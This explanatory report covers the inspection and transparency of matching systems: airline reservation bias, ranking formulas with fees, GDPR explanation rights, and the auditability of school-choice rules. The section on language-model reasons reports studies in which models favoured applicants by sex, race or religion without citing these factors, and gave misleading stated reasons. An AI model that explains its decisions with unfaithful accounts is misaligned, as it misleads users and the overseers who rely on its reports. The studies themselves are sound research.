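# Oversight of Matching Systems: Inspection, Transparency and Personal Autonomy

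## What is a matching system?

A matching system selects which people, jobs, goods or offers to bring together. Social media feeds, hiring software, ride-hailing dispatch, school admissions and dating services all use matching systems, and AI agents that search and buy for their users have done so since 2026. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and sets its objective. The participants are the people and firms on either side of the match. They mostly see only the result, which makes it hard to tell why a match was made or whose interest it served. US regulators faced this difficulty with airline tickets in the 1980s.

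In the mid-1970s, US airlines discussed a joint computer reservation system for travel agencies, but United and American pulled out and each developed its own. When a travel agent searched for flights on American's system, Sabre, the results were listed in an order that American had arranged to favour its own flights. American did not disclose this on the screen to agents or passengers. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, 2014) recounts that American's president, Robert Crandall, openly told Congress that preferential display, with the market share it brought, was "the competitive raison d'etre" for having created Sabre. Any operator of a matching system today could ask the question behind what Sandvig calls "Crandall's complaint": why would anyone build and run an expensive algorithm without tilting it in their own favour?

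The other airlines lost out, as did passengers who would have preferred a flight further down the list. Rivals could not easily avoid the dominant systems. Most airlines relied heavily on travel agents to sell their tickets, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, and in many metropolitan markets a single system, usually Sabre or United's Apollo, accounted for over 70 per cent of the revenues booked.

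In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the airlines' economic regulator, required the operators to disclose their sorting criteria and display the flights of participating airlines fairly. United challenged the rules in court and lost in 1985, in the Seventh Circuit's *United Air Lines v. Civil Aeronautics Board*. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported a complaint by Delta that Sabre still diverted business to American, now through the way it used elapsed travel time to rank flights. Delta calculated that one diverted round trip a month, worth $200, on each of about 50,000 Sabre terminals would come to $120 million a year. This was a competitor's allegation, and the figure rests on an assumed rate of diversion, not a measured one. But it shows that a small bias on each screen can be worth a great deal to the operator. The complaint also shows that an operator can be accused of choosing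 a criterion for its effect even when the criterion is public and applies equally to every airline.

The rules on reservation systems lasted twenty years. In January 2004 the Department of Transportation, which had taken over the rules, began preparing for complete deregulation but kept its power to act against anti-competitive practices. By then the Department of Justice had said that the internet might erode the systems' market power.

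### Ranking, allocation and introduction

Sabre's lists were a form of ranking. A ranking system orders options and leaves the choice to the user, and it can put the same option at the top of a million screens at once. Social media feeds and search pages work this way. The operator influences users' choices through the order, since few people read to the end.

Allocation is different because the things allocated are limited. A school has only so many places, and a delivery job goes to one courier. Giving a place to one participant means another can't have it, so the system has to decide between competing claims, and participants often get a single answer instead of a list.

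In an introduction, an intermediary chooses one or a few counterparties and proposes a connection. Human matchmakers and headhunters have always done this. Personal agents, which are AI systems that search, negotiate or transact on behalf of one user, can now do it too. The user may never have asked for the introduction and may never learn who else the agent considered.

Real products mix these forms. For example, a ride-hailing service ranks drivers by distance and then allocates one. In each case, the unit to examine is the routing decision, which is a single act of showing, introducing, assigning or withholding a particular option.

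### From profile to feedback

Suppose a nurse opens a job board and sees ten vacancies. Producing that list took seven steps, and each can go wrong without her noticing.

The job board begins with a profile of the job seeker. She wrote part of it herself, such as her qualifications and postcode. The board infers the rest from what she has clicked on, how long she stayed and what similar users did. If she once browsed night shifts out of curiosity, the profile may now mark her as someone who wants them. If she does not know the board has made this inference, she cannot correct it as she could an error in her CV.

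The next step is the candidate search. The board may hold a million vacancies, too many to assess carefully, so a quick filter selects a few hundred. The filter can miss a hospital's vacancy because the advertisement uses an unusual job title. That vacancy never receives a score, so an inspector who later checks every score for bias will not detect the omission.

The board then scores the remaining vacancies. A ranking score is usually a weighted sum of several predictions, with weights that reflect the operator's objective. Suppose the board predicts the nurse's chance of getting each job and the revenue it would bring the board, scaled from 0 to 1. Vacancy A has a 0.30 chance and revenue of 0.1; vacancy B has a 0.20 chance and revenue of 0.6. If only her chances count, A comes first. If her chances have a weight of 0.8 and revenue 0.2, A scores 0.26 and B scores 0.28. B ranks first whenever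 revenue carries more than one sixth of the weight, so the nurse can see the job she is less likely to get at the top of her list even if both predictions are perfectly accurate.

After scoring the vacancies, the job board applies constraints. It removes fraudulent advertisements, caps the number of vacancies per employer, obeys discrimination law and perhaps reserves two places for paying customers. An outsider cannot tell a rule that protects users from one that protects the board's income, because the only visible effect of either is a vacancy that is missing or out of place.

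Presentation covers how many results fit on a screen, which ones carry a label and what the page offers by default. Travel agents could reach every flight in Sabre if they kept paging through the results, but putting a flight on a late screen can have the same effect as leaving it out.

The nurse may then do nothing, or she may click, apply, get the job and later leave. The job board records the outcomes that are easy to measure. It logs a click immediately but may have no record that she quit after three months because of the rota, so a bad match can enter the data as a success.

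Finally, the system uses these outcomes to make its next predictions. If nobody saw a vacancy, nobody clicked on it, and the system counts the lack of clicks as evidence that nobody wants the job. Repeated rounds can reinforce an early mistake until it looks like a fact about demand. By then, even the operator may be unable to tell whether a low score reflects what nurses want or what the board happened to show them in the spring.

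### Deferred acceptance

When places are limited, several people may want the same one, so a matching system needs a procedure as well as scores to decide who gets it. The best-known procedure is deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. One side makes proposals, and each member of the other side provisionally keeps the best one it has received until no proposals remain.

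| Applicant | Prefers, in order | Job | Prefers, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clinic, library, bakery | Clinic | Cleo, Ben, Ana |
| Ben | clinic, bakery, library | Library | Ana, Cleo, Ben |
| Cleo | library, bakery, clinic | Bakery | Ben, Cleo, Ana |

In this example, the applicants propose. In the first round, Ana and Ben apply to the clinic and Cleo applies to the library. The clinic prefers Ben to Ana, so it holds Ben and rejects Ana, while the library holds Cleo. In the second round, Ana applies to her next choice, the library, which prefers her to Cleo, so it holds Ana and rejects Cleo. In the third round, Cleo applies to the bakery, which holds her because it has no one yet. No one is left to propose, so the provisional matches become final, with Ben at the clinic, Ana at the library and Cleo at the bakery.

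This result is stable, meaning that no applicant and employer would both rather have each other than what they got. Ana would still like the clinic, but the clinic prefers Ben, and Cleo would like the library, but the library prefers Ana. Nobody who wants to go around the system can find a willing partner, which is a large part of the procedure's appeal.

If the employers propose instead, and every preference stays the same, the clinic approaches Cleo, the library approaches Ana and the bakery approaches Ben. Each applicant has one offer, so the procedure ends after one round. Cleo is at the clinic, her last choice, and Ben is at the bakery, his second. This outcome is stable too. In general, the side that proposes gets the best result it could have in any stable matching, and the other side gets its worst. Here, Ben and Cleo each end up one place lower on their lists than they would if applicants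 proposed. The rulebook specifies which side proposes, but few applicants will ever read it. A letter telling Cleo that she has a job at the clinic would be correct if the rule is that employers propose, and an error if the rule is that applicants do.

### Agents that make introductions

Deferred acceptance assumes that every participant has submitted a list. Many useful matches never reach that stage, because the two parties do not know of each other or realize that they should be looking. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series by the research group Forethought on tools that near-term AI could make possible, proposes a way to address this problem, called a "magic network" or "background networking".

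The design has three parts. The first is a private profile of what a person wants. Users connect accounts they already have, such as email, social media and chatbot histories, and a language model uses them to write a description of the user's hopes, intentions and abilities. An assistant can interview the user about the points where the description is least certain, and users can also enter "wishes" directly. The profiles feed the second part, a searchable registry of wants and offers, which shows only enough about each entry for a searcher to judge whether to look further. The third part is a set of agents, called helpers, that constantly search the registry for their users. When a helper finds a promising connection, it notifies the user or passes the connection to other software that takes the first steps towards a deal. Groups could sign up as well as individuals.

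Forethought considers such tools within reach of current systems and expects people to pay for them, much as they pay brokers. It sees partly commercial obstacles, since a registry with few members finds few matches and hardly anyone will pay in advance to discover a group that does not exist yet. A harder problem is making profiles private enough to prevent surveillance without giving cover to collusion. The network could be centralised or decentralised. This choice matters a good deal for oversight because a central registry has a single operator to inspect, and that operator also holds a list of what everybody wants.

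No product on sale works quite like this, but parts of it already exist. On 8 September, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presented a personal agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. Within weeks, according to The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, internal data showed that more than 4 million people used Muse in some way each week and more than 3 million of them gave it at least one prompt. The rest used it without prompting it, as might be expected with a proactive agent. On 21 October, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day, or about 2.5 million people. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta expands Muse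 to the U.K*, reported that Muse had expanded to the UK by late November, amid concerns about the user data it might be accessing.

OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September on ChatGPT Pro, a subscription that starts at $100 a month, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. On 2 December, OpenAI added them to the $20 Plus tier. A Dot takes on standing assignments and works between chats. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the examples of a Dot watching for apartments that fit a budget, or noticing that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and starting a refund request once the user approves. Purchases go through a feature called Wallet, which also requires the user's approval, according to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*.

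These agents lack the shared registry in Forethought's sketch. They look for deals and apartments on behalf of one user, mostly among offers that are already advertised. But Meta's Zuckerberg told investors that he wants a large "Muse network", in which billions of agents get more done for people and businesses by working together. One company would then run the agents on both sides of many matches.

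### Whose interests the system routes

The user is the person the system appears to work for, such as a passenger, a nurse or the owner of a Muse. The counterparty is the other side of the match. It may be an airline, an employer, a shop or another person, and it has preferences too. The operator wants revenue or growth. Sabre's operator was also a counterparty, so it wanted more passengers on its own planes.

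Someone other than the user may pay for a matching system. Zuckerberg expects most people to use Muse for free while businesses pay Meta a fee on the transactions Muse helps bring about. Such a fee gives the operator a stake in which transactions happen and a possible motive for steering. Steering means directing users to an option because it profits the operator or a payer, rather than because it suits the users.

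The people and firms that the system never showed to anyone are the hardest to protect, because nothing happens that they could notice. Delta, a large company with its own reservation system, could estimate the value of the bookings it thought it was losing. But a small clinic whose vacancy dropped out at the candidate search knows only that few nurses applied.

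## What counts as a reason for a match?

If that clinic asks the job board why so few nurses saw its vacancy, the board can answer in at least five ways. It can state the rule it applied, which is that the filter passes vacancies whose titles resemble what nurses search for. It can list the data it used, here the title of the advertisement. It can say that a more common job title would have changed the result. It can name what it built the system to maximise, perhaps completed applications or income per visit. Or it can say who paid, if employers who buy promotion skip the filter. All five answers can be true of the same routing decision, so the board can reply honestly and still leave out what the clinic most needs to know.

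### A score with a fee in it

Suppose a dating service ranks candidates for a member by 0.6 × fit + 0.2 × chance of reply + 0.2 × fee. Fit measures how well a candidate matches the member's interests. The fee is what the candidate paid the service for promotion, scaled from 0 to 1. Candidate X paid nothing and candidate Y paid the maximum.

| Candidate | Fit | Chance of reply | Fee | Score | Score without the fee |
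|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

Y ranks first by 0.10. Without the fee, X would rank first by the same margin, so the fee decided the order. The service can still write "matches your interests" under Y's photograph, which is true given Y's fit of 0.7. But it is also true of X, who fits better, so it cannot be the reason Y ranks first.

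A fuller answer may not help the member much. The service could say that it ranks by "compatibility, activity and other factors", which is accurate but doesn't tell her that the fee is one of the other factors. It could list all the data it used, including every profile she has liked, but without the weights she would still not know what mattered.

Saying what would have changed the result looks more promising, because it addresses the comparison between X and Y. But many such statements are true at once. If Y's fit had been 0.5, Y would have scored 0.62 and X would have come first. X would also have come first if Y had paid nothing. An operator that would rather not mention fees can pick the statement about fit. X, however, would want to know that even a perfect fit would have brought X's score only to 0.70, so no improvement in fit alone could have made up for Y's payment.

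A member who sees a "sponsored" label can tell that Y paid, but not whether Y came first because of the payment. If Y had paid but also fitted as well as X, the member would have seen the same label, even though Y would have scored 0.66 and come first without the fee.

The objective is harder to determine, because the formula doesn't show why someone at the service chose 0.2 as the weight of the fee. They may have tried several weights and kept the one that earned the most, or they may have set 0.2 as a ceiling to protect members. Delta's complaint about elapsed travel time in Sabre raised the same difficulty.

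Which answer people need depends on what they are trying to do. In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that people have a claim to information about automated decisions because they need it to act on their own values and to understand where they stand. They do not think this claim covers everything or always prevails. In one of their cases, Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her flat in 2015, after an accident had left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. Her landlord's screening software, CrimSAFE, reported a disqualifying criminal record for Mikhail, who had never been convicted of a crime. The report gave no date, offence or outcome, and the manager turned him down.

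The manager could have accurately said that the building does not accept tenants with disqualifying records. Knowing this rule would not have helped Arroyo, who needed the data to contest it. Catherine Taylor, another of the book's cases, lost a job at the Red Cross because a background-check company confused her with someone of the same name who faced a drugs charge. Unlike Arroyo, she could see the false charge and knew what she had to disprove.

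### Checking the platforms' answers

The dating service's answers so far have all been true, but platforms have also given false ones. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, set up automated TikTok accounts and compared the reasons TikTok gave for its recommendations with what the accounts had done. TikTok told one account that had never posted a comment "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended. TikTok also always included some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, which do little to explain why one person saw the video and another did not.

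That study came out in May 2024 and is now dated. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated older tests of the app's personalisation after three years and found significant changes. The 34 per cent figure shows that a large platform has given its users false reasons on a large scale, but it doesn't show how often TikTok does so today.

A newer and larger test looked at advertisements, which the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 48,511 "Why am I seeing this ad?" notices that volunteers in Germany had collected with a browser extension up to March 2025. Facebook and Instagram nearly always gave specific values, such as an age range. On YouTube, 98.9 per cent of the explanations were no more specific than "your activity".

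X's explanations were more detailed than YouTube's, but none mentioned X's own algorithms. In 88.6 per cent of them, X referred to the advertiser, typically to the people the advertiser wanted to reach. The advertiser only sets the target group, however, and the platform's delivery system decides who within it sees the ad. A user who reads that a company wanted to reach Germans over 21 learns who paid for the ad and whom they were targeting, but not why it was shown to her rather than her neighbour.

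The researchers also checked whether YouTube's explanations were accurate. They created four new profiles: one was not logged in, one had personalised ads switched off, one had personalised ads on but search history off, and one had both on. They ran the same searches, such as "rent a car", on each profile. Across 60 searches, 11 ads appeared on all four profiles. YouTube listed search terms as a reason for these ads on the profile with both settings on. On the other three, it gave only "time of day and general location".

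YouTube probably used the search terms every time and disclosed them to one profile in four. But eleven ads is a small sample, and nobody outside Google can rule out that some of them reached the other profiles for another reason. The design is still good for testing explanations because it holds the match constant and changes only the person who asks about it.

### Reasons from language models

Hiring tools and personal agents built on language models can choose between candidates and explain the choice in the same reply. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the factors behind the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. An incomplete explanation omits a factor that influenced the decision, as "matches your interests" omits the fee. An unsound explanation cites a factor that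 didn't influence the decision, as TikTok seems to have done with the comments.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that influenced models' decisions but that the models rarely mentioned. They had seven models decide which applicants to interview, lend to or admit to university. For each factor that might matter, they produced two versions of an application that differed only in that factor and checked whether the decisions changed. They counted the factor as an unstated influence if the model cited it in at most 30 per cent of the cases where its decision flipped.

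Several models favoured women, or applicants with names common among Black Americans, by roughly three to five percentage points without citing sex or race as a reason. On loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that flipped when the applicant's religion changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and acceptable in the other. A bank that read only the model's reasoning would have seen an ordinary argument about debt. The effects are small, and about a third of them have confidence intervals that include zero.

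There is also evidence on the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models questions such as whether an employee was likely to leave a company, and asked for an answer and an explanation. Other models then predicted the answer for a slightly different employee, with and without having read the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

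gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped observers more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, so its explanations seem to contain some information about the model that an outsider lacks.

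Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every observer into predicting wrongly. In one test, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

These two studies can be reconciled. Knowing about a factor that changes four decisions in a hundred barely helps anyone predict a model's decisions, so an explanation can omit it and still do well on Mayne's measure. That may be good enough for a user who wants a rough idea of why her agent preferred one flat to another, but an inspector looking for discrimination is interested in those four decisions. Developers have released stronger models since both studies, but these may still have the problem, because Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between size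 and faithfulness among commercial models.

People the system passed over instead want to know why it rejected them. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested the reasons small open models gave for rejections when choosing between short profiles, mostly of films and people. If a model said it had ruled out a film because the profile did not mention the director's death, he added a sentence about the death and asked again. For comparison, he instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. If the stated reason had affected the choice, the sentence about the death should have changed it more often than the irrelevant one.

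With one set of three models and four options it did, with an odds ratio of 3.57 and a wide uncertainty range (1.54 to 8.26). With three other models, or with six options, the difference was not statistically reliable. In an earlier pilot, about 32 per cent of the specific complaints were plainly wrong, because the profile contained what the model had listed as missing. The questions were trivia, so the percentage does not carry over to job applications. But a rejected applicant who spends a month acquiring a qualification that a model listed as missing would be relying on the same kind of complaint.

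The dating formula suggests the more direct test of asking a model for its weights. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained models to choose between options such as two flats according to randomly drawn weights, from −100 to +100 for each of five attributes. The researchers inferred the weights a model was using from its choices and compared them with the weights it reported. They concluded that models can describe how they weigh options. However, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing methods for measuring faithfulness do not suit models' explanations of themselves. Still, reported weights give an inspector something to check against a model's choices, unlike a fluent paragraph of reasons.

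### The right to an explanation in EU law

In the EU, people can demand some of these answers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025.

The CJEU case *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer meaningful information. When the customer tried to enforce that decision, the administrative court in Vienna asked the CJEU what the company had to do.

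A company that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how, according to the CJEU's press summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.

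A company may object that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. It must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer gets to see. The customer may never see the company's formula, but national law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

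Of the five answers, the Court clearly requires the data and an account of the rule, and it encourages a statement of what would have changed the result. It does not list the objective or the payer. Arguably, a fee with a weight of 0.2 is part of the procedure "actually applied" and an explanation that omits it is deficient. The Court had no reason to decide this because the case concerned a credit score.

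The right is also limited to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An automatic refusal of a loan or a job may qualify, but the order of two profiles on a dating service probably does not. Only individuals have the right, so the clinic could not use it to ask about its vacancy. Other EU rules cover some of the gaps. Platform workers have separate rights to an explanation, and the DSA requires platforms to state the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, though the Knight-Georgetown Institute has pointed out that each platform interprets that phrase in its own way.

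A reform proposed soon after the ruling could have weakened the right. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Article 22, on automated decisions, now works as a prohibition with limited exceptions, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) complained that the Commission wanted to change this. In February 2026, the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, drew up a compromise text. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed that the text appeared to drop the change.

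The Commission's proposal also covered access requests, which people use to obtain an explanation. Companies could charge for requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, or refuse them, according to the law firm Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*. The effect would depend on who decides what is excessive. In spring 2026 the package was still under negotiation, and the right remained as the Court had described it.

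### Explanations that please or sell

Even when users have a right to an explanation, the operator writes it and has its own reasons to prefer one wording to another. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) notes from earlier research that nonfactual explanations can persuade users to accept a recommendation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites work in which deliberately misleading explanations could be more persuasive than accurate ones.

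Language models also make it easy to write a different explanation for each user and product. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a recommender picked items to suit each participant's stated preferences, and a language model then wrote the accompanying text. Some texts left sustainability out, some mentioned it plainly, and others framed it to encourage a greener choice. The aim was benign, but a shop could use the same method to promote whatever has the highest margin. Such a system produces the text separately from the ranking, so the explanation need not match the reasons an item was recommended.

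Asking users whether they like the explanations will not reveal the problem. In *Understanding the "Why"*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) showed 120 participants explanations in the style of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants generally found them satisfactory, but many doubted that the platforms were disclosing everything, and both judgments may well have been right.

An explanation can also sell a product without saying anything false. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which a personal agent, which was supposed to protect the user from sales talk, asks six shopping platforms for a product and ranks their offers. Two platforms stressed evidence and limitations, two gave a balanced account, and two were confident and selectively positive without inventing any product attributes. The selectively positive pair made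 a third of the offers but took 73 to 78 per cent of the first places in the agent's ranking.

The researchers then had the agent keep a record for each platform. After every purchase, the agent compared the platform's claims with the buyer's review, and it consulted these records the next time. The selectively positive platforms' share of first places fell to between 36 and 41 per cent. Buyers in this market also chose the product known to suit them about 5.8 percentage points more often. A platform that had mentioned a drawback was not penalised when the buyer noticed the same drawback, because the record tracked whether the claims were accurate, not whether the buyer was happy.

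This was a simulation in which one language model played nearly every part, including the 12 buyers who wrote the reviews, so the size of the effect in a real market is unknown. The records also cover only platforms the agent has bought from, which leaves out newcomers and products that never made the shortlist.

Still, the result supports the best reply to the objection, which is to treat an explanation as a claim and test it against records. For a single routing decision, this requires a match record that stores the inputs, scores and payments. With it, an inspector could set Y's fee to zero, rerun the ranking and see X come first, whatever the service had written under Y's photograph. Without independent records, the check is circular. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond the Checkbox* that auditors may end up judging a platform by explanations that the platform itself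 supplied.

The records that operators publish can also be incomplete. The DSA requires the largest platforms to keep public archives of the ads they have shown, including the targeting criteria. Benzaamia and colleagues compared these archives with the notices that users had received. Google's archive lacked 46.5 per cent of the targeting attributes shown to users, and X's lacked 28.9 per cent. When a notice and an archive differ, an outsider can tell that at least one is wrong or incomplete, but not which.

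## Can the people matched check the result themselves?

Participants also have some evidence of their own, because each knows what she asked for and what she got. Economists who study school admissions have worked out when this evidence is enough to show that an operator broke its announced rule.

Suppose three applicants score 90, 80 and 70 on a test for two jobs, A and B, with one place each. All three prefer A. The operator promises that higher scorers choose first, so the applicant who scored 90 should get A and the one who scored 80 should get B. Instead, the operator swaps the two jobs. The applicant who scored 90 can't tell from her own letter that anything went wrong, since for all she knows someone else scored 95. The applicant who scored 80 may think she came top.

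Now suppose the operator has to publish a cutoff for job A, meaning the lowest score among the people who got it.

| Published cutoff for A | What 90 can tell | What 80 can tell |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| 80 (true) | She met the cutoff but did not get A, so the operator broke its rule | Nothing |
| 85 (false) | She met the cutoff but did not get A, so something is wrong | She got A with a score below the cutoff, so the cutoff is false |
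| 95 (false) | Nothing | She got A with a score below the cutoff, so the cutoff is false |

Whatever cutoff the operator publishes, at least one of the two applicants can tell that the match did not follow it. But if the published cutoff is 95, only applicant 80 can tell, and she has little reason to complain because she got the better job. Applicant 90 will find out only if the two compare scores and jobs. The operator could also privately tell applicant 90 that the cutoff was 95 and applicant 80 that it was 80, and then neither would notice anything. A cutoff therefore helps applicants check the result only if everyone sees the same one.

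Applicants also need to know their own scores and how the operator arrived at them. Möller (2026), in *Transparent matching mechanisms*, recalls that in 2020 Boston's public schools wrongly denied dozens of students places at the city's most prestigious exam schools. A tutor discovered the error after noticing that their student's grades did not match the official admission scores.

### Safe deviations

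Möller asks which rules an operator can depart from, on purpose or by mistake, without anyone noticing. A participant has an innocent explanation for what she sees if the announced rule could have produced it, given some preferences the others might have submitted. A departure is a safe deviation if every participant has an innocent explanation. A rule is transparent if it allows no safe deviations, so that whenever the operator departs from it, at least one participant can detect this.

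Participants in Möller's model see more than the three job applicants did. They know everyone's scores and who got what, and only other people's preferences are private. Applicant 90 would notice at once that applicant 80 had got A. Even so, most of the well-known rules are not transparent.

The rule in the job example is a serial dictatorship, in which participants choose one after another in a fixed order. It is transparent because the first person who loses out knows what was still available when her turn came. Möller considers rules that are efficient, meaning that no exchange could make some participants better off without making others worse off, and that give nobody a reason to misstate her preferences. Among these, the only transparent ones are serial dictatorships and close variants in which earlier choices determine who goes next.

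Top trading cycles is an efficient rule, but applicants cannot always tell whether the operator followed it. The system links each applicant to the place she likes best, and each place to the applicant with the highest priority for it. When the links form a closed loop, everyone in the loop gets the place she wanted, and the system repeats the procedure with the rest. Suppose Ivo has the highest priority at the river school and Jana at the hill school, but each prefers the other's school. The rule lets them trade. If the operator instead sends each of them to the school where they have priority, both end up at the school they like less. Each will suppose that the other didn't want to trade, so neither has evidence that the operator broke the rule.

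Möller proves that, under deferred acceptance, a departure is safe exactly when its result is stable. The operator cannot give someone a place that a person with higher priority still wants, because the person passed over would notice. But it can replace the promised matching with a different stable one. For example, it could promise Ana, Ben and Cleo that applicants will propose and then secretly let employers propose. Cleo would end up at the clinic, her last choice. She could explain this by supposing that Ana had put the library first and Ben the bakery, since the library ranks Ana above her and the bakery ranks Ben above her. Ana and Ben could explain their own results in similar ways.

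Participants can check stability one at a time. Each looks at the places she would have preferred and checks whether the people who got them outrank her. According to Möller, this still works when participants see only their own results, as long as they know their own scores and the operator publishes cutoffs. Participants can't check efficiency this way, because nobody can tell from her own result whether someone else would have liked to trade.

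### Comparing notes

Ben and Cleo could expose the operator if they talked to each other. When applicants propose and there are as many jobs as applicants, the procedure stops as soon as the last empty job receives an application, so that job has exactly one applicant. But under this procedure, Ben and Cleo would both have applied to the clinic, since it was Ben's first choice and Cleo ended up there. Both would also have applied to the bakery, which Ben got and Cleo would have tried before the clinic. Cleo and Ana would both have applied to the library, which was Cleo's first choice and went to Ana. Every job would then have had at least two applicants, so the announced rule cannot have produced this result.

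A natural measure of how easy a rule is to audit is how many people must pool what they know to prove a breach. *Auditability in School Choice* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) compares four common rules by how many people this takes in the worst case. Under serial dictatorship, two are always enough. The first person in the order who did not get what she should have and the person who got it instead can prove the breach together, as 90 and 80 could.

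Two people are also enough under immediate acceptance, which works like deferred acceptance except that every acceptance is final. The applicant who lost her place and the one who took it can compare how high each ranked it and who had priority. However, an applicant who puts a popular school first and fails to get in may find her second choice already full, so she might have done better by submitting a false list. Many US school districts have switched to deferred acceptance since the early 2000s, possibly because it is harder to game, though it is also harder to audit.

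Under deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, some breaches stay hidden unless everyone takes part in the check. Grigoryan and Möller's longer paper, *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (2024), shows why with an example. Suppose 100 applicants compete for 100 jobs. Dina wants the hospital most and the museum second, while Emil wants the museum most and the hospital second. The hospital ranks Emil first and Dina last, and the museum ranks Dina first and Emil last. Each of the other 98 applicants has a first choice that nobody else applies for. Deferred acceptance would give everyone their first choice, but the operator swaps Dina's and Emil's jobs.

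Now suppose everyone except Farah, one of the 98, compares notes. They still cannot prove a breach, because Farah may have caused the swap:

1. Farah applied to the hospital first, and it rejected Dina in her favour.
2. Dina applied to the museum, which rejected Emil in her favour.
3. Emil applied to the hospital, which rejected Farah in his favour.
4. Farah took her second choice, the job she now has.

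Only Farah's list can rule this out, and the same is true of each of the other 97. Grigoryan and Möller show that in the worst case the number stays this high even if the operator publishes every assignment, every submitted preference and the cutoffs.

This also matters for professional auditors who work from samples. If an auditor sees a random half of the applicants' reports and results, the sample includes both of the people who can expose a breach of serial dictatorship about a quarter of the time. With 90 per cent of the reports, the chance is about 81 per cent. Under deferred acceptance, even an auditor with 99 per cent of the reports cannot prove the worst kind of breach.

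But many real breaches are much cruder. Chicago's school inspectors audited more than 18,200 elementary school admissions for 2016–17, and nearly 6,900 of them failed. Some principals had screened out applicants over concerns such as attendance, and one had improperly admitted her own four children, a niece and a nephew. The inspectors could establish this without the whole city's preference lists. The swap of Dina and Emil harms two people and helps no one, so an operator would have no obvious reason to arrange it, though it could happen by mistake.

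### Favouritism

Sirguiado and Xie (2026), in *Credibility in School Choice*, therefore count only deviations that benefit at least one participant. They call a rule credible if another participant can always detect when the operator deviates to favour someone. Few rules meet this standard, so they also rank rules by credibility. One rule is more credible than another if, whenever the operator could secretly favour someone under the first, it could also do so under the second.

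The ranking depends on what participants see. The table combines it with Grigoryan and Möller's results.

| Rule | People needed to expose any breach | Credibility if all results are public | Credibility if people see only their own result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Everyone, in the worst case | Credible | Not credible |
| Immediate acceptance | Two | Lower than deferred acceptance | Lower than deferred acceptance |
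| Top trading cycles | Everyone, in the worst case | Lower than deferred acceptance | Higher than deferred acceptance |

When all results are public, a student can prove that the operator did not follow deferred acceptance if she sees a lower-priority student at a school she preferred to her own. She cannot do this if she sees only her own result. Deferred acceptance, unlike top trading cycles, can also leave students who would gain by swapping places, which gives an operator more ways to do someone a favour.

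Sirguiado and Xie think real admission systems are closer to the last column, since families rarely see where other children were placed. An authority that uses deferred acceptance could publish the assignments, perhaps without names. But students would then need to match each assignment to a priority, which may identify a child in a small school.

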